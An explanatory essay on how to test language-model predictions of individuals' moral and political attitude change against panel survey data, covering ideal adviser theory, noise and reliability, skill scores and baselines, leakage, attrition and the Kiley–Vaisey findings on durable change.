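# Testing AI predictions of value change against panel surveys

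## Why forecast attitude change at all

In a panel survey, interviewers ask the same people the same questions several times, often over many years. Each round is called a wave, and a person's answers across waves show whether and when their views changed. Social scientists mostly use panels to find the sources of shifts in public opinion. Panels may also be useful in research on AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to act in line with what people value. Language models can predict how a person's values would develop, and researchers could score those predictions against panel members' later answers.

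Interest in this kind of test comes from what philosophers call ideal adviser theories. What people want is often a poor guide to what is good for them, because they want it out of ignorance or confusion. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the case of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and that milk would make him worse while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines a second Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited imagination and no faults of reasoning. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want the real Lonnie to want if he were to find himself in Lonnie's place, or roughly, "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

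The theory relies on the adviser's advice because the adviser's own wishes would be useless to Lonnie. An essay that crazy88 co-wrote for the forum LessWrong gives the example of a person who wants to see a film. Looking up the times is good for her, but a version of her who knew everything would have no wish to look anything up. The essay traces the idea back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and finds versions of it in John Rawls and John Harsanyi. It also connects the idea to "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an advanced AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, among other improvements.

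Railton's definition covers what is good for a person, and he treats moral rightness separately, but the same device fits moral questions. Suppose Anna, a 45-year-old nurse, thinks the law should forbid doctors from helping terminally ill patients die. On one view, she ought to think whatever she would conclude if she knew how assisted dying laws had worked in every country that tried them, could vividly imagine the position of patients and relatives, and made no mistakes in reasoning. This hypothetical process is called idealized reflection, and its exact conditions vary between theories. A language model given Anna's opinions can produce an answer within seconds, for instance that after full reflection she would accept assisted dying with strict safeguards.

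Nobody can check whether that answer is right, because neither Anna nor anyone else has ever been in the ideal state. Lonnie's case is easier, because Railton can point to Tad, a traveller in the same condition who drinks clear fluids and feels better while Lonnie stays listless. Tad's recovery is indirect evidence that the advice was good. A change of mind about assisted dying brings no such recovery. Teaching Anna the facts wouldn't help much either. Railton warns in a footnote that giving people the information and abilities of their ideal selves may disturb their psychology and so alter what one hoped to measure.

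*Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, an essay on the same forum, argues that there is no single, unchanging set of human values for an AI system to learn.

Researchers have tried to get closer to idealized reflection by predicting judgments that people reach slowly. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018) considers tasks that people solve through analysis, gathering outside information and talking with collaborators, such as judging a criminal trial. A program's prediction about a trial can be checked against the jury's verdict, but idealized reflection has no such outcome to check against.

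### The proposal as a procedure

The proposal is to test the model on something nearby that does have an answer. People change their moral and political views in ordinary life, and panels record some of those changes. A researcher would run the test as follows:

1. Choose a panel that has asked a moral or political question in the same words in several waves.
2. Fix a cutoff date somewhere in the middle of the series.
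3. Give the model one person's record up to that date and nothing later.
4. Have it forecast the same person's answers in the later waves.
5. Compare the forecasts with the real answers, and with those of some simple rule, such as assuming that people repeat what they said last time.

If a panel asked Anna the assisted dying question every two years from 2016 to 2024, the model might receive her answers up to 2020 and forecast her answers for 2022 and 2024. The researcher then repeats this for thousands of other people. Forecasters call this a backtest, a test in which the model forecasts past events as if they were still to come.

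A comment by Yudkowsky under the LessWrong essay helps explain why anyone would expect this to bear on ideal advice. He describes two steps. The AI first builds a model that accurately predicts how a person makes decisions. It then alters the model, for example by replacing the person's beliefs about the world with better ones, and works out what the altered version would choose. Suppose someone is about to drink a glass of bleach that she believes is water. An accurate model predicts that she will drink it. Once the model is altered so that she knows the glass contains bleach, it predicts that she would choose water instead. A backtest tests only the first step, whether the model accurately predicts her decisions.

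Between waves, panel members undergo ordinary drift, which is any lasting change in their attitudes, from any cause, good or bad. Anna may come to accept assisted dying because she read the evidence with care, because her father died badly, or because her new colleagues all accept it and she is tired of arguing. All of these count as ordinary drift, and we can't tell them apart from her survey answers alone. Idealized reflection includes only changes that the theory counts as improvements. A good score at forecasting ordinary drift would not settle whether that skill is evidence of skill at predicting idealized reflection.

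Some changed answers are response noise rather than drift. People misread questions, waver between "agree" and "strongly agree", or answer according to their mood that week, then return to their earlier answers by the next wave. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) built a statistical method to separate changes that persist from changes that don't. The method requires repeated answers from the same people.

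### Why the same people have to answer twice

Most of what the public hears about changing values comes from repeated cross-sections, surveys that ask a new sample the same question each time. These surveys show how a population's values change but not how any individual's do, and the two can differ completely.

Imagine a country of 1,000 adults, half of whom supported assisted dying in 2020. In 2024 half of them still do. A repeated cross-section would report 50% both times, and a newspaper might conclude that nobody's mind had changed. Suppose a panel had followed all 1,000 and found this:

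| | Support in 2024 | Oppose in 2024 | Total in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported in 2020 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Opposed in 2020 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total in 2024 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

One adult in five has switched sides. The encyclopedia entry *Panel Studies* calls this kind of table a turnover table and treats it as the starting point of panel analysis, because it shows both gross change (200 people here) and net change (zero). A repeated cross-section gives only the row and column totals, which reveal only the net change.

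Real electorates do this too, on a smaller scale. Pew Research Center's *Voters rarely switch parties, but recent shifts further educational, racial divergence* (2020) draws on five interviews with the same 11,077 registered voters between September 2018 and July 2020. By the end, 9% of those who had initially identified with or leaned toward the Republicans had moved to the Democrats. The same share of Democrats had moved the other way, so the overall balance between the parties barely changed.

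The extra waves also matter because some voters left their party and came back within two years. Nearly nine in ten voters ended the period with the party they started with, but only about eight in ten named that party in all five interviews. An analyst with only two waves could have counted the voters who returned as converts or as loyalists, depending on which two waves they were.

Conversely, total support can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 500 of the same 1,000 adults are supporters. Over some years, the 100 oldest die, 20 of whom were supporters, and 100 young people reach adulthood, 80 of whom are supporters. There are now 500 − 20 + 80 = 560 supporters, so support has risen from 50% to 56%.

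Kiley and Vaisey note that in 1972 over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later the view was so rare that the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since that year, dropped the question. Such a decline could come from people changing their minds, from younger people replacing those who never did, which sociologists call cohort replacement, or from both. According to *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024), recent American research suggests that most opinion change happens mainly through cohort replacement, though gay rights appear to be an exception, where individuals did change their minds.

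Ideal adviser theories concern a particular person, so the backtest needs data that track individuals. A program could forecast a national trend very well by counting births and deaths, without predicting what would lead Anna or anyone else to reconsider. Analysts can use successive cross-sections to follow people born in the same decade and estimate how much of a trend is due to generational replacement, but this still gives them only group averages.

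There are many panel surveys. The General Social Survey ran panels between 2006 and 2014. Britain has Understanding Society, which the UK Data Service's *Analysing change over time* describes as the largest household panel in the world, with about 40,000 households. The German Socio-Economic Panel has run for 41 years and interviewed more than 28,000 people in 2023.

### Four predictions that are easy to confuse

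Papers on language models and surveys often speak simply of "predicting" what people think. The word covers at least four tasks.

The most common task is to predict a current answer that the model hasn't seen. For example, a researcher hides Anna's answer on assisted dying and has the model guess it from her other answers to the same questionnaire. *Aplaud* (2026) calls this personalized survey response prediction and defines it as predicting a person's answers to unseen questions from their answers to a prior set in an existing survey. If Anna is religious and opposes abortion, the model can make a fair guess at her view on assisted dying without predicting how her views will change.

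Panel data don't by themselves turn this into forecasting. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports a study that used an American panel with 16 waves between April 2020 and January 2021. For each wave, the researchers gave the model a person's demographic details and their answers to other questionnaires *in that same wave*, and the model filled in the answers it hadn't seen.

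Predicting a later answer is a different task. The model gets Anna's record up to 2020 and has to predict her answer in 2024. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested this with the LISS panel, an online panel of Dutch households. They set the cutoff at 2023 and had language models predict answers that the same respondents gave from then on. In one task, the models received answers to the panel's recurring core studies and predicted answers to one-off surveys. A second task reversed the roles. Because the evidence and the targets came from different questionnaires, the design measures how well a model predicts later answers, but not whether it can predict that someone will change their answer to the same question.

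A model that predicts change has to get that departure right. In practice, this is very different from predicting a later answer, because most people don't change their answers over short periods. In the Pew data, a rule that repeated each voter's 2018 party would have been right about 2020 in nearly nine cases out of ten, but it would have missed every voter who switched. A language model could match that accuracy in the same way, by learning that people tend to repeat themselves. To predict change, it must identify which people will move and in which direction.

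Another task is to predict the result of reflection, meaning what Anna would conclude under the ideal conditions. No panel wave records this answer, and it may not resemble the answers she gives in later waves. She might drift toward acceptance over the next decade, yet favor her original position if she had full information and reasoned clearly.

### What the model receives

Researchers often use the term "digital twin" for a language model prompted or trained with one real person's data to answer as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reserves the term for models of an individual. A prompt that describes only, say, a Republican woman in her sixties represents a segment of the population, and no amount of processing will recover the individuals in that segment.

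The most limited input is demographic. Jia and colleagues had 34 background variables for each respondent, including age, income bracket and household make-up. They ran one version of their test on these alone, to see how useful demographics are for prediction without any record of opinions.

Researchers can also give the model a person's past answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from the German panel, whose 2023 wave alone has more than 900 question-and-answer pairs per person. Researchers can put such a record into the prompt unchanged or first have a model condense it into a written portrait. Jia and colleagues also tried combining a summary with the past answers most similar to the target questions, measuring similarity by shared words in one version and by meaning in another.

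Interviews provide the richest material. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, starting with their life stories and moving on to their views of current issues. Each person's full transcript, nearly 6,500 words on average, went into the prompt. Unlike a ticked box, an interview can contain a person's reasons for a view and their account of how they came to hold it. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the target questions, so that it could learn how answers usually go together before it predicted a given person's answers.

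What to leave out of the prompt depends on the task. Park and colleagues were predicting unseen answers, so they withheld each participant's answer to the target question and removed questions that overlapped too closely with others. Otherwise the model could have copied the answer from its prompt. In a backtest of change, Anna's earlier answers to the same question belong in the prompt, because the forecast is about whether she moves away from them. Anything from after the cutoff should be excluded. An interview recorded in 2024 would spoil a forecast for 2022, and so might news reports in the model's training data about how opinion had shifted by 2022. This problem, called leakage, is harder to prevent in training data than in the prompt, because the person running the test writes the prompt but seldom chooses the training data.

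## How a forecast of change is scored

Suppose a panel survey asks about assisted dying on a seven-point scale, where 1 means the law should never allow it and 7 means it always should. Anna answers 2 in 2020 and 4 in 2022. Her view may have moved two points, or it may have stayed near 3 while her answers varied around it. A researcher can't tell which from these two answers alone. A model that forecast 3 for 2022 missed her answer by one point in either case. It predicted half of the change if her view moved, but if her view stayed the same, it did well only by correcting for a first answer that was too low.

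### Attitude plus noise

Survey methodologists deal with this by splitting each answer in two. In every wave,

observed answer = underlying attitude + response noise

and between waves,

new attitude = old attitude + durable change.

The noise averages zero, is unrelated to the attitude, and starts afresh each time. Durable change carries over into every later wave.

Political scientists have argued for sixty years about what causes the noise in survey answers. Philip Converse suggested in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on current issues and answer more or less at random. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to vague questions and answer categories. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, find neither explanation sufficient and attribute a large part of the inconsistency to randomness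 in how people choose. The cause hardly matters for scoring, because no forecaster can predict the next wave's noise, whatever its source.

With only two waves, an analyst can't tell a population full of noise from a population full of converts. A third wave helps, because durable changes pile up over time and noise doesn't. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, used this to estimate the reliability of 265 questions in the General Social Survey, from interviews with the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people. Their formula multiplies the two correlations between neighboring waves and divides by the correlation between the first wave and the last:

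reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) ÷ r₁₃

If attitudes never changed, all three correlations would be equal, and the formula would give that shared value as the reliability. If there were no noise, the correlation over the whole period would equal the product of the two shorter ones, and reliability would be 1. Real questions fall between these two cases. For example, if the correlations are 0.6 over each shorter period and 0.5 over the whole period, reliability is 0.72.

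The median was 0.92 for facts such as age and schooling, 0.71 for beliefs and values, and 0.66 for attitudes. So on a typical attitude question, about a third of the variation between people is noise. Questions about race had a median of only 0.49, while those about the end of life, Anna's subject, were all above 0.70. The formula assumes that the first wave affects the third only through the second. Hout and Hastings suspect this was false for questions about employment during the 2008 recession.

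### Error, skill, correlation and probability

The basic measure of a forecast is its mean squared error. The researcher subtracts each forecast from the person's actual answer, squares the difference and averages the squares over everyone. If a model's forecasts for three people are off by 0, 1 and 2 points, its error is (0 + 1 + 4) ÷ 3, or about 1.67. Because the differences are squared, one large miss raises the error more than several small ones that add up to the same number of points.

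An error of 1.67 means little by itself, because some questions are easier than others. Weather forecasters met the same problem long ago, since anyone can forecast sunshine in a desert. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, which is usually an unskilled one such as chance, the long-run average or "persistence", the assumption that nothing will change. In a panel, persistence is the last-answer baseline. As a formula,

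skill = 1 − (model's error ÷ baseline's error)

A model with an error of 0.9 against a baseline of 1.2 has a skill of 25%. A model that does worse than the baseline has negative skill.

A forecast can show skill for many reasons, so researchers may also check whether the forecast changes track the observed ones. They subtract each person's last answer from both the forecast and the new answer, then correlate the two differences. The overall scale of the forecast changes doesn't affect this correlation. A model that forecasts every change at a tenth of its actual size can still score perfectly, which is a reason to report the correlation alongside the error.

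Many moral questions have only two answers, and there the useful forecast is a probability, such as a 20% chance that Anna will switch sides. The Brier score handles these by treating the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and squaring the gap between that number and the forecast. If Anna's true chance of switching is 20%, a forecast of *q* has an expected score of

(*q* − 0.2)² + 0.16

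which is lowest when *q* is exactly 0.2. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, because forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe. Counting right and wrong guesses lacks the property. It favors answering "no switch" for everybody who is less than 50% likely to switch, so it rewards a model for never naming anyone.

Even a proper score needs the right baseline. In the previous section's imaginary country, where one adult in five switched sides on assisted dying, the last-answer baseline gives everyone a 0% chance of switching and has a Brier score of 0.20. A forecast that gives everyone a 20% chance scores 0.16, which counts as 20% skill over that baseline even though the forecast treats all 1,000 people alike.

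### An invented panel

The same thing happens on longer scales, and an invented example shows how large the effect can be. In a large panel, people's underlying attitudes have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1.5. Each wave adds noise with a variance of 0.5. Between one wave and the next, attitudes also change durably, and these changes have a variance of 0.2. They are independent of people's starting attitudes and leave the population average unchanged.

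A person's observed change is their durable change, plus the new noise, minus the old noise. Its variance is therefore 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.2, of which only one sixth is durable. The table gives the results for six forecasts of the next wave.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Skill over last answer | Correlation with observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last answer | 1.20 | 0% | none (it forecasts no change) |
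| Last answer, shrunk towards the average | 1.075 | 10% | 0.32 |
| Average of the last two answers | 1.00 | 17% | 0.42 |
| Last answer plus the coming durable change | 1.00 | 17% | 0.41 |
| True starting attitude | 0.70 | 42% | 0.65 |
| True starting attitude plus the coming durable change | 0.50 | 58% | 0.76 |

Shrinking works because of regression to the mean. Among people who answer 7, noise raised more answers than it lowered, so as a group they will answer a little lower next time. Real differences make up 1.5 of the total variance of 2.0, or 75%, so the best forecast from one answer keeps 75% of that answer's distance from the average. If the average is 4, someone who answered 7 gets a forecast of 6.25 and someone who answered 1 gets 1.75. These forecast changes correlate at 0.32 with the observed changes, which many social scientists would consider a respectable result, even though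 the forecasts contain no information about whose attitude will move.

A forecaster who could see each person's true attitude at the start would cut the error to 0.7 and reach 42% skill. This also requires no foresight, because the entire gain comes from removing the noise in the earlier answer. Language models may be able to achieve part of this gain. Anna's two-hour interview, or her answers to 900 other questions, could reveal her current attitude better than one answer on a seven-point scale. A model with such a record could beat the last-answer baseline by a wide margin even if it predicted no change for anyone.

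Correctly predicting change raises the score surprisingly little by comparison. A forecast that adds the exact shift in each person's attitude to their last answer scores 17%. Simply averaging each person's last two answers scores the same, assuming that durable change was happening at the same rate before. The two forecasts differ by only 0.01 on correlation, so these scores can't reveal that only the first one predicts the shifts.

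Even with perfect knowledge of both the starting attitudes and the durable changes, the error stays at 0.5, because the new noise remains.

Researchers can reduce the noise before scoring a forecast. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) found in *The Strength of Issues* that averaging many questions on the same broad issue removes much of the measurement error. If the invented panel asked four questions about the same attitude, each with independent noise, the noise variance of the average would fall from 0.5 to 0.125. Durable change would then make up 44% of the observed change instead of 17%, and a model that predicted the durable change would be easier to distinguish from one that didn't.

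### The baselines a fair test needs

Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, notes general agreement in weather forecasting that the most accurate naive forecast should serve as the reference. A mixture of persistence (predicting that the last observation will repeat) and the long-run average is more accurate than either alone, but forecasters had mostly ignored this when choosing their reference. He warned that using the mixture as the reference would lower the skill scores of many operational forecasts. Shrinking a survey respondent's last answer towards the average produces the same kind of mixture.

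A fair test of value forecasting needs at least four baselines:

- The last answer.
- The average of the person's past answers. In the invented panel, averaging three answers does slightly better than averaging two (an error of 0.98), while a fourth brings the error back to 1.00 because it is out of date.
- The last answer, shrunk towards the population average.
- A simple regression, which learns from earlier waves how much weight each past answer deserves and may add a few facts such as age and education. With two past answers in the invented panel it would put a weight of 0.53 on the newer and 0.34 on the older, for an error of 0.96 and a skill of 20%.

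A model deserves credit for what it adds to the best of these baselines. Another baseline could be the same model's estimate of Anna's attitude at the cutoff date, made from the same record. Any improvement on that estimate can't come from a better reading of her views at the cutoff. In the invented panel, going from the true starting attitude to perfect foresight cuts the error from 0.7 to 0.5, a skill of 29% that comes entirely from foresight.

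Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, a study of daily behavior that used home sensors to record people's movement, sleep and similar habits for up to 2.7 years. A program can predict much of what a person will do next week from their typical behavior, so the researchers used each person's own average as the baseline and measured how much a stretch of recorded history improved the forecast. The 20 days just before the forecast improved it considerably, while equally long stretches from further back improved it 84–98% less. The older records still identified the person almost as well as recent ones did, so a record can identify someone well but give little evidence of how they are changing.

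Researchers in other fields have made the mistake that these baselines guard against. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes the "illusory predictability" of scientists' future h-index, a measure based on how many of their papers are often cited. Forecasts of the index looked very accurate, mainly because it is cumulative, so next year's value is mostly this year's.

### Retest agreement as a benchmark

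Some researchers compare a model's accuracy with how consistently people answer the same question when asked twice within a short time. They treat that consistency as the best any model could do.

Jenke and King set out three conditions for such a retest. Nothing relevant may happen between the two questions, the respondent must have forgotten the first one, and people who drop out in between must be no more or less consistent than those who stay. The first two conditions conflict, because a longer gap helps people forget but gives them more time to change. Their solution is to repeat a question within one survey, with a few similar questions in between. Most of their questions asked people to choose between two options, such as candidates, each described by a list of attributes. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents gave a different answer the second time, compared with the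 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

If answers about assisted dying were that noisy, perhaps no one in the imaginary country really changed their mind, even though one adult in five switched answers.

Retest figures depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which presents a dataset for building digital twins of over 2,000 people, reports an average retest accuracy of 81.72% over 17 tasks, using a measure that gives partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found a retest correlation of 0.61 on 49 questions from the same dataset, answered twice with a median gap of about four weeks. It first subtracted the average answer to each question, so the correlation measures only how consistently people differed from the average. Comparing a model's score with a retest figure calculated differently could make the model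 look much better or worse than it is.

A long gap between interviews causes a different problem, because some people will have changed their minds and the correlation between their two sets of answers will understate how reliable those answers are. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) notes this about one of its human benchmarks, which comes from General Social Survey interviews two years apart.

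A model's accuracy can exceed retest agreement. Suppose Anna's attitude is fixed, but her answers are noisy, so she says "oppose" 80% of the time and "support" 20% of the time. Two of her answers will agree with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A model that always forecasts "oppose" will be right 80% of the time. It predicts her next answer better than her earlier answer does because only the earlier answer contains noise. Matching or exceeding retest agreement therefore shows only that a model predicts her usual answer well.

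### What happened with 484 outcomes

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a large competition of this general kind, on life outcomes instead of attitudes. The Fragile Families Challenge was held in 2017 and used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Teams received nearly 13,000 variables per family, collected between the child's birth and age 9, and predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction.

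The organizers measured accuracy with R², which is skill with the population average as the baseline. The best of the 160 teams reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression with only four variables did almost as well. Three described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, at age 9. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues later interviewed 40 families from the study to find out why their lives had been hard to predict (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024).

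The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to how often the teenager ate breakfast. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, chose the best one on one part of the data and scored it on another, so that a chance fit wouldn't be mistaken for accuracy. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average for everyone.

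They then compared each winner with a deliberately crude benchmark, a regression on the single variable with the strongest linear link to the outcome. Their "skill" is the winner's R² minus the benchmark's, not the ratio defined above. The median skill was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was only 0.06. For household income, the winner and the benchmark both had an R² of 0.53.

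Height looked like an exception only because the benchmark left out the child's earlier height. The winning procedure had an R² of 0.62, against 0.33 for the benchmark, which used only the child's sex. On the ratio formula, that is a skill of 43%. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age 9 to the benchmark, its R² also reached 0.62.

Few of the 484 outcomes resemble a moral attitude. One that comes close is whether the child's main caregiver said religious faith was an important guide in daily life. On this outcome, the winner had an R² of 0.30 and the benchmark 0.22, a skill of about 10% on the ratio formula. A model can get a high R² by distinguishing devout people from people who were never devout, so these scores are not evidence that the winner predicted changes in faith. In the invented panel, the last-answer baseline has an R² of 0.45 even though it always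 predicts no change.

Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine learning tools, not language models, to make predictions six years ahead in children's lives, so we can't infer from their figures how well a language model would forecast adults' views. But their results show that a forecast using thousands of variables and a lot of computing can be barely more accurate than one based on a single well-chosen number, and that an impressive skill score may disappear when the baseline is better.

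### Leakage

Beating a good baseline doesn't show that a model can forecast change if the model has already seen the results. News reports in its training data can raise its score a lot, even if it has never read Anna's own answers.

Suppose that everyone in the invented panel also shifts half a point towards support between waves. The last-answer baseline's error rises from 1.2 to 1.45. A model that has learned of the shift from the news can add half a point to each person's last answer, which brings the error back to 1.2. It earns a skill of 17%, even though it predicts the same change for everyone. Researchers can check for this by adding the same average shift to the baseline and measuring how much of the skill remains.

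A strict backtest also leaves out other people's later answers, because these can leak information about the period being forecast. In the Fragile Families Challenge, teams trained their models on the age-15 outcomes of half the families and predicted those of the other half. Salganik and colleagues point out that forecasting age 15 from the earlier waves alone would have been harder. Cantrell and colleagues used a similar design and acknowledge that it may inflate their results, since patterns learned from one period can fail in the next.

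The most reliable remedy is to forecast a wave that the model can't have seen. Every panel has a period when its staff have collected a wave but not yet released it, and the Challenge's organizers used one. The answers are still secret then, but the model's training data may cover events in the intervening years. To exclude those events too, researchers need a model whose training ended before the interviews began, and they should record its forecasts before the answers are released. Telling a newer model to ignore what it has learned since 2020 doesn't guarantee that it will.

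Mistakes in preparing the data can also give a model information from the period it is meant to forecast. Mahmood and colleagues split each record by date and left a gap around the split, so that no history window or forecast period crossed it. Cantrell and colleagues dropped four outcomes because the dataset's missing values had already been filled in with estimates based on earlier waves, which would have let their models get credit for reproducing those estimates.

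### Losing panel members

Some people stop answering the survey. If Anna leaves nursing, moves to another city and ignores the interviewer's letters, the researcher can't score the forecast for her. She may also be the kind of person whose views were changing. Jenke and King note that if those who stay are more consistent than those who leave, a panel will understate how often people change their answers. In that case, the last-answer baseline will look stronger than it would in the full population. Cantrell and colleagues left out families with a missing outcome, so their scores describe only those who could still be reached and answered.

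Jenke and King account for missing panel members by reporting a range. Suppose 800 of 1,000 panel members return and 160 of them have switched sides. The rate is 20% among those who returned, but the true rate could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the missing 200 switched, to 36%, if all of them did. Jenke and King applied this approach to a 1948 election panel in Elmira, New York, and found that between 11% and 33% of people had changed their reported vote choice within a month.

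Ranges work less well for mean squared error. On a seven-point scale, one missing answer could add a squared error of up to 36, so the range soon becomes too wide to be useful. Researchers can instead give more weight to the remaining panel members who most resemble those who left, for example in age, housing and how often they had changed their answers before. This works only if members with similar records also change their answers in similar ways.

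*Capturing Campaign Effects*, a book on election research, discusses combining a panel with fresh samples of the public. Fresh samples can show whether the people still in the panel resemble everyone else. They can also help with panel conditioning, the effect that repeated interviews may have on people's answers. For example, being asked about assisted dying every two years might lead Anna to think about it more. The book describes these mixed designs as very attractive but says they raise serious, unsolved statistical problems.

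## How much Americans' attitudes durably change

In the invented panel, one sixth of the change between waves was durable by assumption. In real panels researchers have to estimate that share, and sociologists have disagreed since 2020 about how large it is. If it is close to zero, a backtest can't distinguish a model that forecasts changes of mind from one that doesn't, because hardly anyone durably changes their mind.

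### Two accounts of a changed answer

Kiley and Vaisey compare two simple models of how a person answers the same question year after year. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the one before:

new answer = previous answer + new influences

Whatever moved Anna in 2022 remains part of her starting point in 2024. In the settled dispositions model, each answer starts from a baseline that formed before the panel began:

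new answer = fixed baseline + temporary influences

Here, whatever moved Anna in 2022 has worn off by 2024. Kiley and Vaisey use "updating" for any move to a new baseline, whether from learning or any other cause, so it matches what we have called ordinary drift. A person counts as "settled" if their answers vary around the same point, even if they have barely any opinion and their answers vary widely.

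Much social theory depends on which model is right. If adults' attitudes are settled, public opinion changes mainly as younger generations replace older ones. Theories in which adults adopt their friends' opinions, follow party leaders or become more polarized all assume that people update their attitudes.

A third answer separates the models. Suppose Anna is settled and says "oppose" 80% of the time and "support" 20% of the time. There are four ways for her to switch between the first wave and the second:

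| Answers in three waves | Probability | In the third wave she |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose, support, oppose | 12.8% | goes back |
| Oppose, support, support | 3.2% | keeps the new answer |
| Support, oppose, oppose | 12.8% | keeps the new answer |
| Support, oppose, support | 3.2% | goes back |

A person with a settled view might still give one answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. Over three waves, she has a 16% chance of switching between the first two and keeping the new answer in the third, and a 16% chance of switching and then going back. These chances are equal for any split. So if everyone is settled, half of those who switch between the first two waves will keep their new answer by chance. People who have durably changed will mostly keep it, so any excess over half is evidence of updating.

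Kiley and Vaisey's equation extends this idea to questions with any number of answers:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

The constant α absorbs any shift shared by the whole population. β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, from 0 when people answer at random to 1 when they are perfectly consistent. The key parameter, φ (phi), is the share of the weight given to the more recent answer. If everyone is settled, the two earlier answers are equally good evidence of a person's baseline opinion, and φ is 0.5. If everyone updates and there is no noise, the first answer adds nothing to the second, and φ is 1. For a backtest, a φ of 0.5 therefore favors using the average of a person's past answers as the baseline, while a φ of 1 favors using the last answer.

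### The test on 183 questions

Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 items from the General Social Survey, covering attitudes, self-descriptions and behavior. People in the survey's three panels, which began in 2006, 2008 and 2010, were interviewed three times over four years. For each item, Kiley and Vaisey fitted the equation once with φ free and once with φ fixed at 0.5. They compared the two versions using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favors a closer fit but penalizes extra parameters.

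The fixed version fit better for 75 of the 183 items, about 40%, so these showed no evidence of updating. They included many questions on abortion, civil liberties, race and gender. The other 108 showed some, but usually not much. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

One of the higher estimates, 0.62, was for whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered in all three waves, 257 switched between the first and the second. If the underlying opinions of all 257 had stayed the same, about 129 would have kept the new answer in the third wave, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that only the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change.

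This is probably an undercount. Suppose all the durable changers among the 257 kept their new answer, and half of the rest did too. Reaching 147 would then take 37 durable changers, plus 110 of the other 220. Those 37 are still only 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey count fewer than 1% as durably changed on most items and no more than 5% on any, so durable change would be rare even if the true figures were twice as high.

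Some of the items with the most updating referred to something that had itself changed. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ, but only because a new president took office between the 2008 and 2010 interviews. φ was 0.95 in the panel that spanned this change and 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within the Obama years. Other items described behavior that the people around us help to keep up, such as attending church or going to bars. Party identification also showed a lot of updating at all ages, whereas calling oneself liberal or conservative showed little.

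Answers to all six questions on gay rights showed updating. Support for legal marijuana was also rising in these years, but Kiley and Vaisey found much weaker updating on that question and attribute most of the rise to cohort replacement. They could not explain some exceptions, such as why views on premarital sex and on abortion for women in poverty showed some updating when neither subject was unusually prominent at the time.

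Only 22 of the 108 items with some updating showed a reasonably consistent difference between younger and older people. Younger people updated more on most of these. There was no evidence of updating after age 30 on trust in other people, political ideology, or whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, which is close to Anna's question. Older people updated more on eight items, including whether aging parents should live with their children, perhaps because few people think about this until their own parents are old.

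A φ near 0.5 doesn't prove that hardly anyone changes, because small shifts in many people could produce the same φ. In the invented panel, everyone's attitude could be changing durably between every pair of waves, yet the best weights on the last two answers were 0.53 and 0.34. That gives a φ of 0.53 ÷ 0.87, or 0.61, almost the same as for the abortion question. Noise pulls φ towards 0.5, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. When they count changers, they assume that a few people change durably and everyone else stays the same.

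### A second method, with all three answers

The equation compares the two models only by how well they predict the third answer. People who answer the same way twice and then change add very little information to this comparison. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, addressed this with structural equation modeling. This technique tests how closely a small set of assumed relationships can reproduce patterns in a dataset, in this case the average and variance of the answers in each wave and the covariances between waves.

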